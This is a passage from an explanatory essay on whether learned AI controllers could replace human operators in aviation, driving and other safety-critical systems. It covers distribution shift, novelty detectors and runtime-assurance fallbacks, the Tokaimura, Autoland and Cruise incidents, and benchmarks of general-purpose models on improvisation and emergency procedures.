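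To narrow the range, researchers could simulate a sample of malfunctions from the cockpit audits and see what happens if the pilots don't respond. They would also need to decide whether to leave conventional automation on, because it already handles some failures without human help.

The uncertainty matters less if the question is only about improvisation. A hypothetical controller might cause no accidents and recover from every disturbance for which somebody has prepared a response, but lose the aircraft whenever the situation calls for improvisation. It would have as many fatal accidents as today's crews if such situations arose on 2 flights in 10 million. Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, so that is about eight flights a year, equal to the number of fatal accidents in 2025 according to Transportation Today. If the controller also caused half as many accidents as crews do,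 it would match them with about five such flights a year. If it caused as many as crews do, it would match them with between one and two.

The 14 accidents that Sarter and colleagues examined run from 1988 to 2018, roughly one every two years, and in some of them the crew mostly used existing procedures. For crews to save more than eight flights a year by improvising, the true rate would have to be more than about 17 times as high. It could be, because the list was a selection and a successful rescue may prevent an accident entirely. Still, the well-known cases alone are too few to justify keeping pilots if an AI controller were otherwise perfect. The case for keeping them depends much more on the errors that a real controller would make and the ordinary disturbances it would fail to handle.

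The formula is also too simple in some respects. It treats *d* as a property of the aircraft and its surroundings, but operators can lower it by acting early. Sarter and colleagues describe pilots who overhear radio calls between controllers and the aircraft ahead, and start discussing a possible diversion before anyone tells them to. Removing such a crew might raise *d* as well as change *r*. The formula also counts accidents rather than deaths, so United 232 is a failed recovery even though 184 people survived. Counting deaths would capture most of that crew's contribution.

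Even the total risk of flying is hard to estimate from one year to the next. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports that fatality risk, its measure of the potential for loss of life, rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025 because of a small number of accidents. The net effect of human operators on safety could be quite different in driving, where ordinary human mistakes account for more of the danger. The safety records of driverless cars offer a more direct test of that effect.

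### Tokaimura

Some of the accidents in *e*ₕ come from the same readiness to adjust that saves other flights and plants. One of the worst cases was a shortcut at JCO's uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo.

On 30 September 1999, three workers there were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and if on average at least one of them splits another atom, a chain reaction sustains itself. Uranium-235 made up 18.8% of this batch, compared with less than 5% in the fuel the workers usually handled, so a much smaller quantity could start a chain reaction.

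The approved procedure guarded against this by limiting the amount of uranium and using a vessel with a safe shape. Workers were supposed to dissolve uranium powder in nitric acid in one tank and then pass the solution through a tall, narrow column, where neutrons would escape through the sides before they could split many atoms. The column also controlled how much solution went on to the next tank, a wide one with a limit of 2.4 kilograms of uranium.

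About three years earlier, JCO had changed the procedure without the regulator's approval and let workers dissolve the powder in steel buckets. The three men went further to save time, skipping the column and pouring the solution through a funnel straight into the wide tank. A chain reaction began during the seventh batch, when the tank held about 16 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. The workers saw a blue flash, and the radiation alarms went off.

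The reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours, because cooling water around the tank reflected neutrons back into it. JCO had no plan for a chain reaction, so its staff had to improvise. They took turns going in briefly to drain the water, then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. Two of the three workers died of radiation injuries, one after 83 days and the other after seven months. The authorities evacuated about 160 nearby residents and told some 310,000 people to stay indoors. In 2003 a court convicted six JCO employees, including the head of the plant, of negligence.

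The workers' shortcut was an adaptation in the broader sense, a change that made the job quicker. It was not improvisation in the strict sense, because they had a procedure that worked and no emergency forced them to abandon it. They knew from experience how the equipment behaved and had often done the same thing with less enriched uranium, but nobody had taught them what the higher enrichment changed. They had no warning during the first six batches either. Operators can correct an improvised response if its effects show up gradually, but a chain reaction starts once the quantity passes a threshold.

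### Shortcuts that usually work

Airline crews get similarly misleading feedback when they take risks. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft's speed, descent or configuration is still outside set limits at the height where they should have settled. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and climb away. In the cockpit audits that the FAA working group used, crews abandoned only 3% of unstabilised approaches. They landed within every limit in 87% of them, and in the remaining 10% they landed safely but exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Crews that judge the rule by their own results will conclude that they can safely ignore it.

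Climbing away is difficult too, and 98% of the crews that did so exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, so continuing an approach may sometimes be sensible. But the Flight Safety Foundation reports, also from audit data, that flights with more deliberate rule-breaking had more mismanaged threats and errors and more often got into an undesired state. These flights had about as many threats as others, so harder conditions are not the obvious explanation. Careless crews may both break more rules and manage threats badly, in which case forcing them to comply would help less than one might expect from these figures.

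An adjustment can also go wrong in seconds. Leveson describes a Tupolev Tu-204 that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, which did not trigger the switches in its landing gear, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers were deploying as usual and, with little runway left, quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. That would have been the right response on almost any other landing, but without the reversers the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

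### Hollnagel and Leveson

Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much a system should depend on such adjustments. Erik Hollnagel argues that things go right because people continually adjust their work to the conditions they find. They have to adjust because procedures leave gaps and systems change faster than anyone can describe them. He calls the usual concern with preventing failures Safety-I and proposes adding Safety-II, the study of how everyday work succeeds. Holbrook and colleagues explain that, in his view, an organisation that defines safety as the absence of accidents has nothing to measure in a year without accidents.

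In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects most of this. She writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything, so Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man. Many designs already assume that operators will step in when equipment fails. She also complains that Hollnagel rarely defines his terms, and calls his talk of systems that "work" meaningless. She argues that relying on operators' adjustments is an old practice of industries that had many accidents and blamed their workers for them, so Safety-II would be "a giant step backward". She says engineers have to build resilience into the whole system.

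The Tokaimura accident supports Leveson's complaint about definitions. The bucket method produced fuel for about three years without an accident. Anyone who defined "going right" by the result would have counted each batch as a success to learn from, although JCO had already given up one of its safeguards. Hollnagel's defenders can reply that observers should also check safety margins, by asking how much uranium is in the tank or how fast the aircraft is approaching. That answers the objection, but someone has to set those margins, which is the engineering work Leveson wants to put first.

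The best argument on Hollnagel's side is that every design in use has gaps. Once Flight 232 had lost its hydraulics, only the crew could help the people on board, because it was too late to improve the design. Leveson's side can reply that the valve Douglas designed afterwards would protect every aircraft that had it, whether or not its crew could improvise.

A writer at Surfing Complexity, a blog on software and safety, considers milder forms of the two positions compatible and concludes that depending on human adaptation is "both dangerous and inevitable". Holbrook and colleagues also call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary. That seems right in practice, since a company can design out known hazards and still study how its staff cope with the rest. But Leveson and Hollnagel still disagree about how far engineers can predict what a complex system will do, and Leveson is much more confident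 that they can.

Neither of them makes a good case for simply replacing operators. Leveson sees operator error as a symptom of a badly designed system, and lists adding automation to push operators aside among the usual wrong responses to it. Her approach would mainly reduce *d*, by removing hazards before any controller has to handle them. In the worked example, if better design made dangerous disturbances ten times rarer and the crew's skill stayed the same, an error-free controller would need to recover from about 98.4% of them instead of 99.8%. Safer hardware would therefore make automation easier to justify. But her confidence depends on engineers knowing the design well enough to predict its behaviour, and they can predict a learned controller's behaviour much less well, because nobody wrote out the rule it follows.

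## What a learned controller does in an unfamiliar situation

Because engineers know how training selects a learned controller's rule, they know to expect trouble in situations unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call these situations "out of distribution", and call the difference between the training data and the conditions in service "distribution shift". The outcome in an unfamiliar situation depends on what action the rule happens to produce, whether the system detects that the situation is unfamiliar, and what fallback it has.

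### What training leaves open

Engineers score each action with a loss, a number that is higher the worse the action is. Training looks for the rule π with the lowest average loss over the situations in the data:

training loss(π) = average of loss(π(*o*)) over situations *o* in the training data

Passengers and neighbours care about a different average:

operating loss(π) = average of loss(π(*o*)) over situations *o* that occur in service

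Suppose a fraction ε of the situations in service are of a kind that the data lack, while the rest resemble the data. Then

operating loss(π) = (1 − ε) × (loss in familiar situations) + ε × (loss in new situations)

Training reduces a controller's loss in familiar situations, but the training data does not directly constrain its loss in new ones. Two controllers with the same training score can therefore behave in opposite ways when a situation is unfamiliar.

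For example, a car's training data might include thousands of recordings in which an obstacle blocks one lane and the driver steers around it through the other. The controller could learn the rule "steer around obstacles" or the rule "steer around obstacles if the other lane is free, and otherwise stop". Both rules fit every recording, so the developers cannot tell from the training score which one the controller learned. If a fallen tree blocks both lanes, a car following the first rule will hit it.

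A learned controller sometimes handles an unfamiliar situation correctly, because neural networks often extend patterns sensibly. A car trained on red and blue vans, for example, will probably brake for a green one. But a network outputs an action for every input, even when that action isn't sensible. It has no built-in way to recognise that its training doesn't cover a situation, whereas an operator at Three Mile Island realised that nobody had written a procedure for what was happening.

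One bad action can also lead to more, because it changes what the controller observes next. Suppose a controller trained by imitation makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, and a run has 100 steps. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it will make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If a mistake puts it in a situation the recordings don't cover, and every later action is wrong too, it will average about five mistakes per run.

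### Seven driving models on altered roads

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, used CARLA, a driving simulator popular with researchers, to measure how far performance falls. They built 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same road, traffic and starting point, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes a single thing about that scenario.

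Some changes, such as a construction cone in the next lane, should make no difference. Others put an unfamiliar object in the way, such as an animal where the standard scenario has a pedestrian, and the car has to steer around it or brake. The most demanding changes call for behaviour that is rare in the training data, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. None of the seven learned driving models tested had trained on the altered routes.

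| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average fall was 22.8%. The formula in *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, shows that this is relative to each model's score on the familiar routes. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The two models that did best on the familiar routes lost the most.

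The four strongest models performed worst in scenarios that required unusual behaviour, where a score combining success with driving quality fell by an average of 53.6%. Perception errors cannot fully explain the drop. PlanT 2.0 gets the exact position of every object from the simulator instead of using cameras, yet its combined score on fully blocked roads fell by 69.5%. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

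In another scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, even though it has lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and so detects a solid surface whatever is printed on it.

These are research models tested in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. Commercial developers have far more varied data and can add separate safety checks. The researchers also tested a hand-written planner that they had extended to cover the new scenarios. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, which shows that a car can complete the routes but not that hand-written rules work better in unexpected situations.

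### Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

If the system could detect when it was outside its training data, it could at least stop relying on the learned rule. Engineers have several ways to estimate whether a situation is unfamiliar.

Engineers can detect unfamiliar situations by training several networks, perhaps five, on the same data from different random starting values. The networks learn to give similar answers in familiar situations, but their answers can differ elsewhere. A monitor measures the spread of the answers and raises an alarm when it is too wide. Steering angles of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 degrees suggest a familiar road, while −20, −8, 2, 11 and 15 degrees suggest an unfamiliar one. This method fails if all the networks have learned the same mistaken pattern, because they could then all steer into a fallen tree without triggering the alarm.

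*Distance from the training data.* The monitor reduces each input to a list of features *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and compares each one with its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the training data. In its simplest form,

distance² = ((*f*₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((*f*₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

On a power grid, every reading could be within its normal range while the combination is new, such as a heavy northward flow when a particular line is out of service. The simple formula misses new combinations because it treats the features separately. More complex versions account for how the features vary together, but they still cannot detect a difference that none of the features captures.

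*Reconstruction error.* A network learns to compress each training input into a short code and rebuild the original from it. It usually rebuilds familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, so a large difference between input and copy triggers the alarm. But a small, dangerous object adds little to the total error when the rest of the image is ordinary road, and a wall with a road printed on it might cause almost no error.

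Better engineering can improve all of these, but only up to a limit. Any detector amounts to a set *D* of inputs that trigger the alarm. Its detection rate is the probability that a new situation produces an input in *D*, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a familiar one does. For every possible *D*,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − overlap

where the overlap is the share of probability that the two distributions of inputs have in common. If new and familiar situations overlap by 30% in what the sensors register, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 71% of the new ones. Improving on that takes a sensor that can distinguish them.

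Developers also do not know in advance what the new situations will be. If a detector leaves some inputs outside *D*, a new kind of situation could produce only those inputs, and the detector would miss it every time. A detector that scores well on one collection of strange images may therefore score poorly on the next. Monitors also face what Alur and colleagues describe as a lack of ground truth, because there is no correct answer to compare the system's output with while it is running.

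Even a perfect novelty detector would miss familiar dangers, such as a child running into the road, and would flag unfamiliar but harmless things, such as a cone in the next lane.

### One true alarm in a thousand

Even a good detector has a further problem, because novel situations are rare. Suppose one operating hour in 100,000 is novel, and a detector catches 99% of those hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others.

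| In 100,000 hours | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (1 hour) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Familiar (99,999 hours) | about 1,000 | about 98,999 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct, because familiar hours, when any alarm is false, far outnumber unfamiliar ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one in 100,000 familiar hours.

Even a 1% chance of a false alarm per hour is hard to achieve. A monitor that checks ten camera frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if its errors were independent, it could raise a false alarm only once in 3.6 million checks. Consecutive frames are similar, so the requirement is looser than that, but still strict.

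A second detector helps if the two make false alarms independently and the system responds only when both agree. There would then be about ten false alarms in 100,000 hours, and roughly one alarm in 11 would be correct. Detectors trained on the same data usually make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller than this.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding to it causes little disruption. With these figures, an effective response is worthwhile if missing a novel hour is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis operating ten hours a day would have about 300 false alarms a day and a novel hour every three or four days. That would be manageable if each alarm only sent a question to a remote helper, since Waymo's cars in California alone already stop for help about 1,760 times a day. But no airline would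 accept having to divert at every alarm, which would cause more than 1,000 unnecessary diversions a day even if each of the world's 38.7 million flights a year lasted only an hour. Whether the same detector is good enough therefore depends on the fallback.

### Handing control to something simpler

Bajcsy and Fisac argue in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) that a system must tightly couple the detection of unsafe inputs to a way of avoiding the harm. Control engineers have a design for this called runtime assurance. A learned controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a monitor checks each action it proposes. If an action fails the check, a switch gives control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance. The safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller, so it doesn't require engineers to understand how the learned controller works.

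The monitor has to act early because, as Bajcsy and Fisac explain, an action that breaks no safety limit now can still make a later failure unavoidable. In their example, a car is approaching a traffic jam at high speed. Accelerating does not cause a collision immediately, but soon no amount of braking will prevent one. The monitor therefore has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the proposed action.

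For a car that brakes in a straight line, it can calculate the answer. The car needs a distance of

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *b* the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 + 75 = 90 metres. The monitor must switch to emergency braking before the queue is closer than that.

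The monitor does not need to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. It can brake for a row of hay bales just as it would for a queue of cars, provided the sensors register them, so it avoids much of the false-alarm problem. However, if it depends on the same perception software as the learned controller, it will miss the same obstacles.

The calculation also assumes a dry road. On a wet one, where the brakes might slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 165 metres to stop. If braking began only 90 metres from the queue, the car would still be travelling at about 21 metres per second (47 mph) when it got there. Engineers could assume a wet road at all times, but then the car would brake too early on most days. Bajcsy and Fisac describe the same trade-off for assumptions about people. The safest approach has usually been to rigidly assume the worst about what others might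 do, which often makes automation too cautious even in ordinary encounters.

To keep a system usable, designers narrow the assumptions and write them into its operating domain. The guarantee then covers every situation that satisfies those assumptions, including many the learned controller has never encountered, but not events that break them, which include some of the worst surprises.

### Relearning a damaged aircraft

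A controller can also measure how the system now behaves and adjust to it, instead of using a fixed fallback. Engineers call this adaptive control. Its main attraction for aircraft is that nobody has to predict the damage in advance.

Suppose that one degree of elevator normally changes an aircraft's pitch rate by 2 degrees per second every second. Engineers call this number the effectiveness, *k*. After damage to the tail, the controller moves the elevator by 3 degrees. It expects a change of 6 and measures 3, so the true effectiveness has fallen to 1. A simple adaptive controller corrects its estimate a little at a time:

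new estimate of *k* = old estimate + μ × (measured change ÷ elevator movement − old estimate)

With a step size μ of 0.5, the estimate goes from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. As it falls, the controller makes larger elevator movements to get the intended response. A real flight controller estimates many such numbers together on the same principle.

Such a controller would not depend on simulations like those that misjudged the MD-11's speed without hydraulic power, because it measures the change directly.

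The controller has to move the controls to learn their effect. If the elevator hardly moves, turbulence masks its effect and the formula produces a badly wrong estimate. Larger test movements would give clearer measurements but could overload a damaged tail. A large step size lets the controller adapt quickly but makes it react to noise, while a small one may leave it too slow to save the aircraft.

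Adaptation also stops working when the controls run out of travel. If a manoeuvre used to need 15 degrees of elevator and now needs 30, and the elevator can move only 20, even a perfect estimate of the elevator's effectiveness will not help. On United 232, where none of the normal control surfaces worked, an adaptive controller would have been no use without access to the engines.

### Autoland over Colorado

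Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells a fallback for pilots called Autoland. The system was first certified in May 2020, on a Piper M600, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026). A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then selects an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, contacts air traffic control and lands.

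Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, aboard a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports, quoting the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. When the cabin air became too thin, the emergency systems engaged automatically, as designed, and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, for the landing.

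The pilots were conscious and could have taken back control. The operator said the pilots left the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use only part of the "all-or-nothing" system. They relied on the captain's emergency authority under section 91.3, watched the system, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

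Meanwhile, Autoland was incorrectly announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. In one broadcast, two miles south of the airport, it announced a landing in 19 minutes. The tower controller concluded that the King Air could not communicate, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The aircraft flew a wide circle, lined up with runway 30R and landed safely. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (ABC News, 2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and an emergency autoland system had activated. The FAA's statement supports the basic facts, but the account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer.

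The fallback did what its designers intended, and its trigger was much simpler than a novelty detector. Cabin pressure is a single number, and engineers know the level at which people lose consciousness. The loss of pressure threatened the pilots but left the engines, flight controls and navigation working. The fallback also had an obvious safe state to aim for, stationary on a runway with the engines off.

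The incorrect broadcast shows how inferring a cause from a trigger can go wrong. The air was thin, but the message was based on an assumption that this had disabled the pilots. In this case, the mistake mainly caused confusion, and the controller's response would have been sensible if the message had been true.

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only this one recorded activation outside testing. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. Even a system that worked only 5% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. It is also unclear whether Autoland saved these two pilots, who might well have landed by themselves.

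A better argument for it is an accident in which nobody could take over. AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash* reports that an unexplained loss of cabin pressure probably incapacitated the pilot of a business jet over the eastern United States in June 2023. All four people on board died. A system that needs no conscious human would have had a good chance of preventing the accident if the aircraft was otherwise sound.

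### The Cruise collision

The fallback behavior of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made an accident in San Francisco worse. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the accident to a fraction of a second.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver moved off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

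| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.78 seconds before | Pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | Cruise car starts sending braking and steering commands |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 seconds after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stops |
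| 1.83 seconds after | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 seconds after | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 seconds after | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

In a blog post, Cruise said its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. Exponent found that a human driver would probably have hit her too. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to order full braking at the moment she landed in its lane. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers this too generous in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He points out that the car had tracked her as she stopped in traffic and as the Nissan hit her a few feet away, and could have treated any of this as a warning. The Nissan and the pedestrian were both familiar objects, and the software checked whether either would enter the car's path, but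 it did not consider that they might collide with each other.

The decision to pull over is less controversial, since Exponent and Koopman agree that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise had designed the car to make an emergency stop and stay there after the more serious kinds of collision, and to move to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after others. The choice of fallback depended partly on which side had been hit.

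To classify the collision, the software looked up where it had last tracked the object, a pedestrian, before the impact. She was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly calculated that she was beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have had no reason to move, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

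Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them as belonging to a person. The car eventually stopped because a simple check, unrelated to pedestrians, found that the rotation of one rear wheel no longer matched that of the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

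Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback worked as designed, but the system had misdiagnosed the event. This problem is likely to recur, because a system with several fallbacks has to identify what has happened to choose between them, and it is least likely to do that correctly when the event is unfamiliar.

Industry standards call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the state with the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is usually a good idea, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another collision, but it is a terrible idea when somebody is under the car. Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, the car should at least have needed authorisation from Cruise's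 remote staff to move. Instead it moved off after a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected when it was already pulling over.

Designers can add a rule for this case now that they know about it. After any impact that might involve a person, the car could stay where it is until a human has looked underneath. That would protect the next pedestrian, though it would block some lanes. Designers still would not know which other circumstances would make a sensible fallback dangerous.

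### When no safe state is within reach

Autoland and the Cruise car both tried to stop in a safe place. Autoland succeeded because its designers had identified the right state and the aircraft could reach it. The Cruise car had already stopped, and staying there would have been safer than moving to the place it was trying to reach. A fallback therefore needs a known safe state, an accurate enough picture of the situation to recognise it, and enough time and control to reach it.

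How demanding this is varies greatly between systems.

| System | State the fallback can aim for | What has to work until then |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stationary, away from traffic | Brakes, steering, and detection of people around and under the car |
| Airliner | Stationary on a runway | Lift, steering, and enough height or thrust to get there |
| Nuclear reactor | Shut down and cool | Cooling, for days |
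| Power grid | None that keeps everyone supplied | The balance between generation and demand |
| Air traffic control | No aircraft left in the air | Separation of every aircraft until it lands |

A car is the easiest case because it can usually stop within seconds, but stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire. A reactor can stop its chain reaction almost as quickly, but it still needs cooling afterward, as Fukushima Daini did.

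An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so a fallback has to choose somewhere to land. On Flight 1549, a fallback that only selected runways would have had no good option. Engineers could add rivers to the list, and a way to check whether they are clear of boats and bridges. A longer list would not have helped United 232, which could reach a runway but could not land on it safely.

Power grids and air traffic control can't safely stop the way a car can pull over. Protective equipment can cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but a complete shutdown is itself a failure. If the software at an air traffic control centre becomes unreliable with 200 aircraft in its airspace, the centre can stop further departures at once, but someone or something still has to keep those 200 apart until they have landed or left.

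## Whether general-purpose AI models can improvise

When a system cannot reach a safe state, a fallback that only stops or lands it is not enough, and something has to devise a new response. One candidate is a general-purpose model, a large AI model trained on broad data for many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A controller trained for one plant has only that plant's data, while a general-purpose model has also learned from physics textbooks, manuals, accident reports and a great deal of text about everyday objects. That training may well let it identify firefighting water as a way to rinse a chemical off someone's skin, which the older emergency-response program had no way to discover.

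Engineers put a general-purpose AI model in the control loop by connecting it to software tools that let it read instruments and set controls. Researchers call a model used this way an agent. They have mostly tested agents on separate parts of improvisation, such as finding a substitute tool, learning how an unknown system behaves, or working through an emergency in a simulated cockpit.

### New uses for familiar objects

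*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents 1,683 everyday problems, most of which require using an object in an unintended way, such as a wine bottle as a rolling pin. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, wrote each problem and revised it twice, first adding a detail that ruled out the previous solution and then adding objects that didn't help. Human checkers judged 377 of the problems unsolvable.

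GPT-4 gave a feasible and efficient answer to only 18.9% of the solvable problems. It gave an infeasible answer to 37.5%, and a typical mistake was proposing to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen answer from 252 British participants was correct 65.1% of the time. Most of the seven models scored between 35% and 42%, though GPT-4 came closer to the human result. With several answers to each problem, the majority was right on 79.3% of problems for people and 73.3% for GPT-4. People tended to solve a problem perfectly or fail completely, while GPT-4's results more often fell in between.

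Later tests require more precision about why an object would work. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models about 14,000 tasks that required naming both an object and the part of it that would do the job, such as the hard tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, the models picked the right object 51% of the time, but got both the object and the part right only 19% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, reached 26%.

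That 19% is hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generated the database of parts and uses, and wrote each task by starting from an answer and building a problem around it. Yet when GPT-5.2 was given the problems to solve, it picked the intended part only 18% of the time. Perhaps finding a use is much harder than writing a problem about one. The scoring may also have been too strict, because it accepts only one part as correct. An AI model screened out tasks with better alternatives, but some of the "wrong" answers may still have been good ones.

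*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models by showing them pictures of numbered objects and asking which ones to use for a task. At the hardest level, the usual tool was missing and the model had to find or assemble a substitute, such as a coin for turning a screw. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 49.5% of these right, while five human testers got between 82% and 89%.

Newer models do better at choosing tools. For *ToolDex*, Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed people doing kitchen and household jobs with both standard and substitute tools, then tested models on scenes from the recordings. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each named a workable tool 80% of the time. The scoring was more lenient than Zhang's, since a model could list several tools and was right if any matched the one the person had used. The two results therefore can't be compared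 directly to measure progress, but models now usually name at least one suitable object.

### Learning how an unknown system behaves

In an unfamiliar emergency, the operator may have to find out what the controls now do. The closest general test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out what each move does, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview version with six games of eight to ten levels, each level adding a new rule. The designers avoid language and specialist facts, so a model cannot succeed just by recalling what it has read.

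People can solve every game environment in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), while the best of the leading AI systems scored about 0.5% in March 2026. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's results page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models ran in comparable, provider-neutral harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

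The 62.7% score reflects both how many games the system finished and how few actions it needed compared with human players. A system therefore cannot score well by trying everything, which makes the result more relevant to operators. By the autumn of 2026, there was clear evidence that AI models could learn an unfamiliar system by acting on it, which was still open to dispute in the spring.

An emergency still differs from these games in several ways. The games pause until the player moves, whereas an aircraft without engines keeps descending. A player who wastes a move loses points but can recover. The preview version allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, while the crew of Flight 1549 had one descent of 212 seconds.

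Real operators explore when they have time, as the crew of Qantas Flight 32 did before landing. The crew had to choose tests that would not make things worse, and they could do so because they already knew how an undamaged A380 flies. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to exclude that kind of knowledge, so it doesn't measure the caution or expertise that the crew relied on.

### Language models as operators

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Beihang University in China, is the most detailed test of language models in an operator's job. It used simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, a single-engined Cessna 172S and a twin-engined Piper Seminole, and 73 emergency tasks based on the aircraft's handbooks, including engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend. The model acted as the second pilot, who watches the instruments and operates the systems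 while somebody else flies. It had no checklist or copy of the emergency procedures and had to rely on its training.

Each of 12 models attempted every task three times. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal in the handbook procedure without breaking a safety rule at any point, even briefly. These are the four most successful models:

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks right in all three runs | Runs with no safety violation |
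|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |

The weakest model succeeded in 12.3% of its runs. In two-thirds of all the failures, the model achieved the critical results but left some other required item undone. In almost a third, it missed something critical.

The test measures procedural work well, but every task in it has a handbook procedure that fits, so a model could score 100% and still be unable to improvise. The scores are more useful for setting a limit on how far to trust a model with the rule-based work that accompanies improvisation, such as the restart checklist on Flight 1549.

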